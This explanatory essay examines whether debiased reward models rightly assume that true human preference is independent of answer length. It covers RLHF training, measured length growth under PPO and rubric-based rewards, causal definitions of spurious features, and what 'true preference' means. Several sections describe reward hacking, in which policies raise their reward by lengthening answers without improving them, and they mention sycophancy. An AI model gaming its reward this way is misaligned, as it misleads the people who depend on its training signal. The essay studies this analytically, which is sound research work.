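# Is true human preference independent of response length? The assumption behind length-debiased reward models

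## How reward models learn from human choices, and how length enters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

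Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Some of that tendency may be right, since a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needed. The part that doesn't reflect people's true preferences is called length bias, and researchers have developed many debiasing methods to remove it. Most of these methods try to make the reward statistically independent of length. That is the right target only if true preference is also independent of length, and nobody has settled whether it is.

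### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one a rater chose. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them, since someone who can't decide whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten can often still tell which of two answers is better.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the study that established length as a central problem in RLHF, used three datasets whose preference labels come from different sources. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, which collects technical questions from the StackExchange sites, the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one. In RLCD, a set of multi-turn conversations, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an added instruction such as to be unhelpful. The label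 is based on that instruction rather than on anyone's choice.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{rater chooses } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $R$ is the reward, and $d$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If the reward model scores the first answer 1.5 and the second 0.5, then $d$ is 1, and the formula gives the first answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, of being chosen. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

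Training compares this probability with the rater's choice and tries to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the rater agreed with the model in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training takes a larger step, moving the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices.

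This loss does not depend on why a rater chose an answer. The score will come to reflect any feature that helps predict choices, and length is an easy one to learn. WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model that could use only which answer was longer would minimize this loss by always scoring the longer one about 0.23 higher, the logarithm of 55.7/44.3. The gap would be the same whether the annotators liked length itself, liked the extra information, or had skimmed.

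### Optimising a policy against the reward

The language model that developers train on the reward is known as the policy. It usually starts as a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then works in a loop: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

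$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. It measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers ($\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$) are from those of the starting model ($\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

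Other ways of using a reward model take less compute. Best-of-N draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy further. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it with N set to 8. They also used their reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained a policy on the new labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate scoring step.

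All of these procedures search for high scores, so they amplify small biases in those scores. If longer answers score slightly higher on average, the highest-scoring of eight answers will tend to be one of the longer ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through flaws in the reward model without giving people more of what they prefer.

### How much of the gain was length

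Several groups had noticed before 2023 that answers get longer during RLHF, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured the increase using reward models and policies built on Llama-7B, a small open model from 2023. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | human annotators | upvotes | instructions to the writing model |
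| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

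The correlations are Pearson coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For each prompt, the team drew eight answers and correlated their rewards with their lengths, then averaged the correlations over prompts. So the correlations do not come from some prompts having longer and better answers than others.

To find the source of the reward gain, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after PPO. If the policy had learned to write better answers of a given length, reward would have risen within the buckets. On WebGPT, only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.82 arose that way. This 2% share is unreliable because the answers before and after training overlapped little in length, which left few to compare. A stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the share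 to 15.1%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. The table shows a larger within-bucket share for Stack, but its answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to lengthen them.

This evidence comes from the reward model's own scores. It shows that reward rose because answers got longer, but it doesn't show whether the longer answers were better.

The most striking experiment dropped the learned reward altogether. The team ran PPO with a score that depended on length alone,

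$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly 156 tokens gets a score of 1, and one of 78 tokens gets 0.5, whatever they contain. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets it did a point better than the learned reward.

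The details of this experiment do not fit well with the common reading that it proves the judges were counting words. The length-only policy wrote 118 tokens on average, against 230 for standard PPO, and came within two points of its win rate. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, no better than chance. Training on length without the drift penalty gave 167 tokens and 53%. The team suspects that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the policy can write longer answers only by describing more. If they are right, rewarding length also produced more useful content. The experiment reflects very badly on the learned reward, which added almost nothing beyond a measure of length, but it is much less clear evidence that length is worthless.

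The judges in these comparisons were also simulated. Twelve automated annotators built on OpenAI models, rather than people, chose between answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The team warns that these annotators may have a length bias of their own.

The 55.7% and the 0.72 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the reward model exaggerated a mild human preference for length. If choices were very noisy and length were the only predictable thing about them, a perfect reward model's scores would correlate with length at nearly 1 even though the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. The pairs that the reward models got wrong are better evidence of a fault. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin by which each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one over several rounds of training. On most pairs the margin stayed near zero. Where a model was confidently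 wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher and the rater had chosen the shorter one. Those are errors judged by the raters' own choices, whatever one thinks about true preference. The team tried a range of remedies, including balancing the training pairs by length, and found none that worked on all three datasets.

The method does not always produce a reward model that favours longer responses, because the result partly depends on what the raters are judging. When the team trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often the most harmless answer.

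Singhal and colleagues wrote that "output length may be a legitimate feature to optimize for," since length may go with informativeness. In the first version of the paper, they said more plainly that a correlation with length need not be spurious, because human raters may have good reason to prefer longer and more informative answers.

### Length under rubric-based rewards

Llama-7B is old, and part of the field has moved from a single learned score to rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A second language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the answer meets the first two, the reward is 0.8. One might expect length to affect such an explicit reward less.

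In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. With a weak verifier, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science. With a strong verifier, they still grew to 2.8 and 1.6 times their original length.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain why. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. An answer can meet more of the first kind by adding sentences. Over the course of training, satisfaction of the presence criteria correlated with length within each prompt (0.525), while satisfaction of the absence criteria had almost no correlation with length (−0.005). Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

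Whether judges preferred the longer answers depended on whether they had the rubric. On the medical questions, with the strong verifier, judges who had it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness, 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 1.02 lower on overall quality. On questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same training made answers only 1.7 times as long, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

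These judges were also language models, and their prompt favored brevity. It listed conciseness among the five qualities to rate, and under its rules an answer with many items and several errors should score below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The team had checked the panel against medical and science experts only on single criteria, not on overall verdicts. The drop in factual correctness is therefore a stronger criticism than the drop in overall quality, which depends on how much the prompt favored brevity.

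Some researchers now plan for growth in answer length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), every run that trains on a rubric judge's reward also penalizes answers longer than 4,096 tokens. The penalty rises linearly from zero to 0.5 at the 8,192-token limit, so an answer of 6,144 tokens loses 0.25. Corrections for length can overshoot, and according to *One Bias After Another* (2026), some newer reward models score concise wrong answers above correct ones.

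### When the correlation is a fault

A correlation between reward and length is a fault only to the extent that true preference doesn't share it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 extra tokens, while the true value of answers rises by 0.2. The length bias is then 0.3 per 100 tokens. A method that flattens the slope to zero overcorrects, marking down better long answers, because it removes the 0.2 that reflects true preference along with the bias. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that people would choose an answer 100 tokens longer about 55% of the time, but the flattened model predicts an even split.

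Work on debiasing often takes for granted that the true slope is zero. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and found that scores rose with length. They wrote that this correlation "contradicts human intent" because length alone should not determine how helpful or harmless an answer is. That reason is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because length could still matter somewhat or correlate with other things that matter.

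Zhao and colleagues are more cautious, even though their method trains a reward model to correlate as little as possible with a prediction made from length. In their Limitations section, they write that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length (a Pearson correlation of truly zero) "remains a question worthy of further investigation". In their test data, the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs.

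They give two reasons to doubt that human preference is independent of length. In tasks such as summarisation and open-ended question answering, people typically rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague answer, and thorough explanations tend to be long. Users also sometimes ask for a longer or more detailed response. Either could make preference correlate positively with length.

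The paper offers no measurements for either reason, and both can be disputed. A thorough answer with evidence differs from a vague one in content as well as length, so people who prefer it may not be choosing it for its length. Length is valuable when a user asks for detail, but that has no bearing on the next user, who may want one line. Someone could accept both of Zhao and colleagues' points and still argue that extra words are worth nothing if the content stays the same.

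## What it means for preference to be independent of length

The claim that people's preferences don't depend on length can mean several things, and some can be true while others are false. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the correlation between preference and length is zero. The objection that padding adds nothing is instead about answers with the same content.

Suppose we draw a prompt $X$ at random from some collection, then draw one of its answers. Let $L$ be the answer's length, $C$ its content (whether it is correct and what information it gives), and $V$ its true value, on the same kind of scale as a reward. Independence can mean any of the following.

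| Sense | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled independence | $P(V \mid L) = P(V)$ | With answers to all prompts put together, length gives no clue to value |
| Within-prompt independence | $P(V \mid L, X) = P(V \mid X)$ | Among answers to one prompt, length gives no clue to value |
| Content-fixed independence | $P(V \mid L, X, C) = P(V \mid X, C)$ | Among answers to one prompt with the same content, length gives no clue to value |
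| No direct causal effect | $V(x, c, l) = V(x, c, l')$ | Making an answer longer or shorter without changing its content would leave its value the same |

The causal claim is about what would happen if someone rewrote an answer, whereas the other three describe patterns among existing answers. $V(x, c, l)$ is the value an answer to prompt $x$ would have with content $c$ and length $l$, and the equation has to hold for every prompt, every content and every pair of lengths.

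### Zero correlation when length matters

Suppose a dataset contains two questions, each with a short answer of 100 tokens and a long answer of 300. One question asks for a fact and the other for an explanation. The true values are:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Explanatory question | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The pooled correlation between value and length is zero because short and long answers have the same average value, even though length matters on both questions, in opposite directions. A reward model that reproduced these values exactly would be uncorrelated with length, and so would one that gave every answer 0.7. We therefore can't use the pooled correlation to distinguish a perfect reward model from a useless one.

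Zero Pearson correlation is also weaker than pooled independence. In the example, the short answers are worth 1.0 and 0.4, while the long ones are worth 0.6 and 0.8. Knowing that an answer is long rules out 1.0 and 0.4, so length and value are not independent. Pearson correlation misses this because it measures only linear association. It can also miss a preference for medium length. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens were worth 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation would be zero.

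Even full independence in the pooled data would not solve the problem. Suppose the long answers' values were 0.4 on the factual question and 1.0 on the explanatory one, while the short answers' values stayed at 1.0 and 0.4. Both lengths would then have the same two values, so value and length would be fully independent in the pooled data. But picking the wrong length would lower the value by 0.6 on either question, more than before. Fawkes and Evans (2023) use the same construction in a proof in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. A coin flip decides whether an outcome copies a variable or reverses it, so the outcome is statistically independent of the variable even though changing the variable always changes the outcome.

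Pooled correlation has another weakness. Reward models learn from preference pairs, which determine a reward only up to a shift for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Adding 1 to the value of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, since only differences count, but it can greatly change the pooled correlation. If the values in the table stay the same but the factual answers have 50 and 150 tokens and the explanatory ones 250 and 350, the correlation is −0.4. Adding 0.2 to the value of both explanatory answers makes it zero, and adding 1 instead makes it 0.8.

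So the pooled correlation between true preference and length has no definite value until someone decides how to compare answers to different prompts. Collecting more preference pairs of the usual kind wouldn't help. If Zhao and colleagues are asking about pooled data, their question has no answer without that decision.

Within-prompt independence doesn't have this problem, because a shift shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out. It is also closer to how developers use rewards. Best-of-N compares answers to one prompt, and shifting the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally doesn't change which policy is optimal under the drift penalty. Removing the pooled correlation doesn't necessarily remove the correlation within prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction on five reward models, it brought the pooled correlation close to zero but left four of them with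 negative correlations within prompts.

### Which senses imply which

Within-prompt independence does not imply pooled independence. Suppose every answer to one prompt has a value of 0.9 and every answer to another has a value of 0.3, whatever its length. If the first prompt tends to get longer answers, length and value will correlate in the pooled data, but only because both depend on the prompt. Within-prompt independence guarantees pooled independence if the answers to every prompt have the same distribution of lengths.

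Content-fixed and within-prompt independence don't imply each other either. Extra words may have no value in themselves but tend to come with extra information, in which case value rises with length within a prompt. Or the benefit of the extra information may exactly offset the time it takes to read, in which case value doesn't vary with length within a prompt, although padding alone would lower it. To infer within-prompt independence from content-fixed independence, one has to assume that longer answers to a prompt have the same content as shorter ones, which is seldom true of real answers.

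If length has no direct effect on value, content-fixed independence follows, provided that $C$ includes everything else that affects value and is correlated with length. For example, if $C$ leaves out tone and longer answers are more polite, value will rise with length at fixed content even though length has no direct effect.

The reverse inference, from content-fixed independence to no direct effect, requires answers with the same content at different lengths. Statisticians call this kind of requirement positivity. If a language model always takes about 400 tokens to explain something, its answers don't show how good the same explanation would be in 150 tokens. The problem also arises in evaluation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as a baseline model's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*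 (2024) warns that this estimate can be wrong where positivity fails, and that the AlpacaEval framework does not check whether positivity holds.

The general point is older than work on reward models. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) built a small model of restaurant reviews. If negated sentences are as common as plain ones in both good and bad reviews, "delicious" appears equally often in each, even though replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning. "Pizza", on the other hand, can predict a good review without affecting whether the review is good. Eisenstein concluded that identifying a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

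### Total and direct effects

Adding length to an answer usually does two things. It brings in more information, which raises the answer's value, and it takes longer to read, which lowers it. The total effect is the whole change in value. The direct effect is the part that remains when the content stays the same. If a longer answer has length $l'$ and content $c'$ instead of $l$ and $c$, then

$$\underbrace{V(x,c',l') - V(x,c,l)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{V(x,c',l') - V(x,c,l')}_{\text{effect of added content}} + \underbrace{V(x,c,l') - V(x,c,l)}_{\text{direct effect}}$$

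Reading time counts towards the direct effect here because padding increases it too.

This split can explain the two-question example. Suppose adding 200 tokens has a direct effect of −0.4 on the reader's preference for either question. The short factual answer already gives the fact, so the extra text adds nothing and the total effect is −0.4. On the explanatory question, the extra text adds information worth 0.8, so the total effect is +0.4. The totals differ only because of what the extra words contain.

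Strictly, a debiaser should bring each effect to its true size, which need not be zero. The reward model in the earlier example adds 0.5 for every 100 tokens, when true value rises by only 0.2. Suppose that 0.2 consists of 0.3 for added information minus 0.1 for reading time, and that the reward model scores the information correctly but also adds 0.2 for length itself.

| Correction | Reward added per 100 tokens | Error against true value |
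|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Remove the total effect | 0 | −0.2 |
| Remove the direct effect | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Match true preference | 0.2 | 0 |

Removing the total effect of length also removes the reward for information, which is what many readers wanted from a longer answer. Doing so is right only if the information is worth exactly the time it takes to read. Removing the direct effect is easier to defend, since few people think padding improves an answer. But it still rewards long answers too much if readers mind the extra reading time, and too little if the user asked for a long answer. A developer who doesn't know the true direct effect could reasonably set it to zero, as long as they make clear that this is an assumption.

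The direct effect is much harder to measure than a correlation because measuring it requires two versions of an answer that differ only in length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos.

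*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way around this when measuring an attribute's effect on a reward model. A language model rewrites each response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of the first rewrite with the original, cancels out the typo corrections because both rewrites contain them. The paper also estimates the effect separately for responses that start with the attribute and those that start without it, since shortening long answers may change the reward by a different amount than lengthening short ones.

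The instructions given to the rewriter determine what such a method measures. Reber and colleagues observe that asking for a "more helpful" response and asking for one with additional relevant information change different attributes. Similarly, asking for a longer answer allows new information, so the method measures something close to the total effect of length, while asking for a longer answer without new information targets the direct effect. Unintended changes also cancel only if the rewriter makes the same ones in both directions. This assumption is demanding for length, because lengthening an answer can add claims and shortening it can remove them.

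### When length counts as spurious

Researchers often call length a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts preference without being a reason for it. Lamparth and colleagues give this an exact definition. They choose a list of measurable features of answers, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth). A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if

$$E\big[V \mid X, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big] \ \text{ does not depend on } \ \phi_i$$

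For length, this means that among answers to the same prompt with the same other measured features, average value does not change with length. This version of content-fixed independence applies only to averages and holds the measured features fixed instead of the full content. Whether it holds also depends on which answers are used to check it.

Lamparth and colleagues also read the definition causally. A feature is causally spurious if it influences true value only through other features on the list, if at all. The two readings agree if the answers vary enough, no unmeasured cause affects both the features and the value, and no influences happen to cancel. Lamparth and colleagues stress that preference data can't fully establish that a feature is causally spurious.

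On their account, length is generally not spurious. They give it a direct path to value through comprehensiveness, and further paths through hedging, sycophancy and the habit of writing more when unsure. Comprehensiveness counts as part of the direct path only because it isn't a separate feature on their list. If someone added a good measure of how much information an answer gives, that path would become indirect, and the only direct effect left might be the effort of reading. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree about whether its length matters directly, because they have measured different things.

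A feature list can also be too detailed. If the other features determined length completely, no two answers could match on them and differ in length, so length would count as spurious only because there was nothing to compare. Lamparth and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, but they admit that their assumption holds only roughly for real text. A very short answer, for example, has no room for many exclamation marks.

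Wang and colleagues use a similar diagram, but they draw a direct path from length to the rater's label and treat it as a bias in the labels. Lamparth and colleagues draw the direct path from length to true value. If raters choose longer answers even when the content is equal, their labels look the same under both accounts, so we can't tell from the labels whether the raters have a real preference or are making a mistake.

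The case for calling length spurious is stronger in mathematics, where the reward model has to predict correctness. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They define length bias as an undesired change in score when a step's length varies but its meaning and correctness do not. This definition concerns the direct effect of length, and for mathematical steps the true direct effect is plausibly zero. Their training loss, however, imposes a different requirement by penalizing the squared Pearson correlation between score and length. They note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so a scorer that judged only correctness could still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* stays closer to the direct-effect definition, since its target is for length to make no difference when correctness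 is fixed, not for rewards to be independent of length altogether.

### Counterfactual invariance

Much of the causal work on reward models builds on Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They wanted to make precise a common test of language models, in which someone changes an irrelevant detail of a text and checks that the prediction stays the same. Let $Z$ be the detail, and $T(z)$ the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

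$$f(T(z)) = f(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody can check this on ordinary data, because each text exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which statistical independence an invariant predictor must satisfy. The required independence depends on the causal structure behind the data, in particular on whether the text causes the label $Y$ or vice versa.

| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
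|---|---|
| Text causes label; a hidden common cause may link $Z$ and $Y$, but selection does not | $f(T)$ independent of $Z$ |
| Text causes label; selection may link $Z$ and $Y$, with no common cause, and the link is purely spurious | $f(T)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |
| Label causes text | $f(T)$ independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |

The examples come from product reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. The type of product could be a hidden common cause, if books attract both warmer reviews and more votes. Under selection, whether an example enters the dataset depends on both $Z$ and the label. The label causes the text when, for instance, a reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes to justify it.

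The two independence conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can do harm. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing, with the review's sentiment as $Z$. Because the product determines the text, the predictor should be independent of sentiment given the label. When they enforced plain independence instead, the model became more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives.

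Raters read answers before choosing between them, so in preference data the text causes the label. Pooled independence is the right condition if a common cause produces the link between length and preference. If the link comes from selection, for example because someone dropped short answers that lost, the condition has to take the label into account. Wang and colleagues apply the theory to reward models with length as $Z$. They enforce pooled independence and also test a variant that enforces independence separately among chosen and rejected answers.

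These conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often a predictor's output changes when $Z$ changes. The conditions can still help in practice. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in reviews so that they carried an irrelevant signal, and enforcing the correct condition reduced the share of predictions that changed with the signal to 1.4%.

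A more basic problem is that a predictor invariant to length may not be what anyone wants. Veitch and colleagues describe a reviewer whose enthusiasm leads to a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm can't use the added detail. They prove that such a predictor leaves out information influenced by $Z$ even when that information would be useful in every setting. If $Z$ is the length a writer aims for, nearly everything in the answer depends on it, since someone with 50 words makes different points from someone with 500. Fawkes and Evans show that when everything depends on $Z$, the only invariant predictors in almost all models with discrete variables are constants, which as reward models would give every answer the same score.

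One can avoid this by letting $Z$ be length with the content fixed, so that invariance means that length has no direct effect. But the theory does not justify the claim that the true direct effect is zero, so someone has to. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, an invariance test concerns a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that neither invariance nor marginal independence is appropriate when the true label depends on the feature.

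The assumption that true preference is independent of length often goes unexamined. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as spurious in mathematical reasoning and tests for invariance by plotting average reward against the length of chosen responses. This plot compares different answers, which may also differ in content, so it shows a correlation, not how the reward would change if an answer's length changed.

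### Measuring bias against human ratings

A definition of length bias doesn't have to assume anything about how value depends on length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied automatic metrics that score translations without a reference translation to compare them with. They define a metric's bias at length $l$ as

$$\mathrm{Bias}(l) = E\big[\hat{\theta}(x,y) \mid \text{length} = l\big] - \theta$$

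where $\hat{\theta}$ is the metric's score and $\theta$ is the true quality, taken from human assessments. If people rate longer translations higher, $\theta$ rises with length and an unbiased metric's score rises with it. The definition counts only the gap between the two as bias.

Their experiments show that how a text gets longer matters, because a metric can penalise added content without penalising extra wording. In one experiment, they joined consecutive segments of error-free translations into longer passages in ten languages. All six metrics scored five segments lower than one, by up to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale. In another, they compared shorter and longer paraphrases of the same translation, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality, and the metrics disagreed. A judge built on the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the shorter version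 40.6% of the time for translations out of English, while one of the trained metrics chose it 56.4% of the time.

Both experiments hold quality constant by design, so an unbiased score should not vary with length in either one. For the joined passages, this assumes that a longer error-free translation is exactly as good as a shorter one. That assumption is reasonable in translation, where the source text determines how much there is to convey, but much less so for open-ended questions, where deciding how much to say is part of answering well.

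Using this definition for reward models requires applying it within prompts. A reward model that ignores length might give both factual answers in the two-question example 0.8 and both explanatory answers 0.6. Its average score is then 0.7 for both short and long answers, which matches the true averages, so its pooled bias is zero at both lengths. Yet it gives the two answers to each question the same score, so it doesn't identify the better one. Checking each prompt separately would reveal the error, but this requires human ratings of short and long answers to the same prompt, and those ratings have to reflect what people truly prefer.

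## What "true preference" refers to

A reward model is biased only relative to some standard. Debiasing papers usually name people's true preferences as that standard but rarely define them. The term could refer to at least four things, and whether a longer answer counts as better can depend on which one is meant.

### Four candidates

A quick choice is what a rater records after briefly comparing two answers. A checked choice is what the same rater would pick after reading both answers in full and checking their claims. An expert judgement is a specialist's view of which answer is better. A reader outcome is how well the person who asked the question fares after reading the answer.

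Suppose someone has had a cough for two weeks and asks whether to see a doctor, and gets two answers that are both entirely correct. The 100-word answer explains that most coughs clear up within three or four weeks and lists three symptoms that call for an earlier visit. The 400-word answer gives the same advice, then describes common causes, suggests ways to ease the cough, and adds two more warning signs near the end.

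A rater with a minute to spend can't check the medical claims, so she may pick the long answer because it looks thorough. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations raise people's confidence in an answer even when it is no more accurate. If she reads both answers and looks up their claims, she may decide that the section on causes wasn't worth her time. A doctor may still favour the long answer for its two extra warning signs. A reader who has one of those signs and reads to the end does best with the long answer, but other readers may do better with the short one.

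Here are some invented figures for the pair. The third column converts the choices into a difference in reward with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Candidate | What we would observe | Correct lead for the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick choice | 60% of raters pick the long answer | +0.4 |
| Checked choice | 45% of raters pick the long answer | −0.2 |
| Expert judgement | 65% of doctors pick the long answer | +0.6 |
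| Reader outcome | 80 of 100 readers act correctly after the short answer, 76 after the long one | negative, but of no definite size |

A reward model that learned the quick choices perfectly would score the long answer 0.4 higher. That lead is 0.6 too high compared with the checked choices and 0.2 too low compared with the doctors. Cutting the lead to zero would bring the model closer to the checked choices but further from the doctors, and the model would still not match any of the four.

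Reader outcomes don't determine a definite reward because they aren't choices. Somebody would have to decide how much four more correct decisions are worth compared with whatever the other readers learned from the long answer. The outcomes also affect the reader rather than the rater, who usually has no cough, so even her most careful choice is a guess about what would suit someone else.

### The argument for subtracting length

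Most debiasing methods make sense only if something like this argument is sound:

1. The choices that raters record reflect their true preferences plus error.
2. Liking an answer for its length as such is an error.
3. Researchers can identify this error and subtract it.

For a pair of answers with lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, the first two premises amount to

$$d_{\text{recorded}} = d_{\text{true}} + b\,(l_1 - l_2)$$

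where $d$ is the first answer's lead in reward and $b$ is the pull of length on the rater. If researchers know $b$, they can subtract the last term and recover the true lead.

Some rater mistakes are easy to identify. A rater who prefers an answer because she overlooked a dangerous dose in it has made an error by anyone's standard, including her own. In this argument, a preference for longer answers counts as the same kind of error.

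Economists have argued about a similar approach for years. People often choose differently depending on how someone presents the options, which is a problem for economists who judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification, treating the inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what each person would have chosen without them.

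### Whether a preference lies beneath the errors

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny that there is always a true preference to recover. They argue that purification models a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a shell of faulty psychology, and that nobody has shown that such a chooser exists.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first, then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups left with either a mug or some money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being handed the mug first hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

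One might reply that a better reasoner would give a single answer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate "nudging" people towards better decisions, define bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The checked choice applies a modest version of this standard.

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether correcting a person's reasoning reveals a true preference. Joe eats in a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect reasoning, information and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent item,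 and following it is not an error in reasoning. Removing every flaw in Joe's reasoning therefore may not reveal a preference that is independent of the display.

A perfect rater could have the same difficulty with the cough answers. She knows that both are correct, what the extra 300 words contain and how long they take to read. There may still be no definite answer to whether a description of common causes is worth another minute of someone's time. In that case $d_{\text{true}}$ is undefined, not zero. Someone who is exactly indifferent would choose the long answer if an editor improved it slightly, while someone with no settled preference might still be unable to choose. A method that sets the true effect of length to zero assumes that the rater is indifferent.

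This objection has limits, as Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. One example is buying the same energy from a supplier that charges more, because prices rank the offers whatever the buyer thinks. Medical facts can similarly rank two answers when one is wrong, but they are much less help in deciding how much detail to include.

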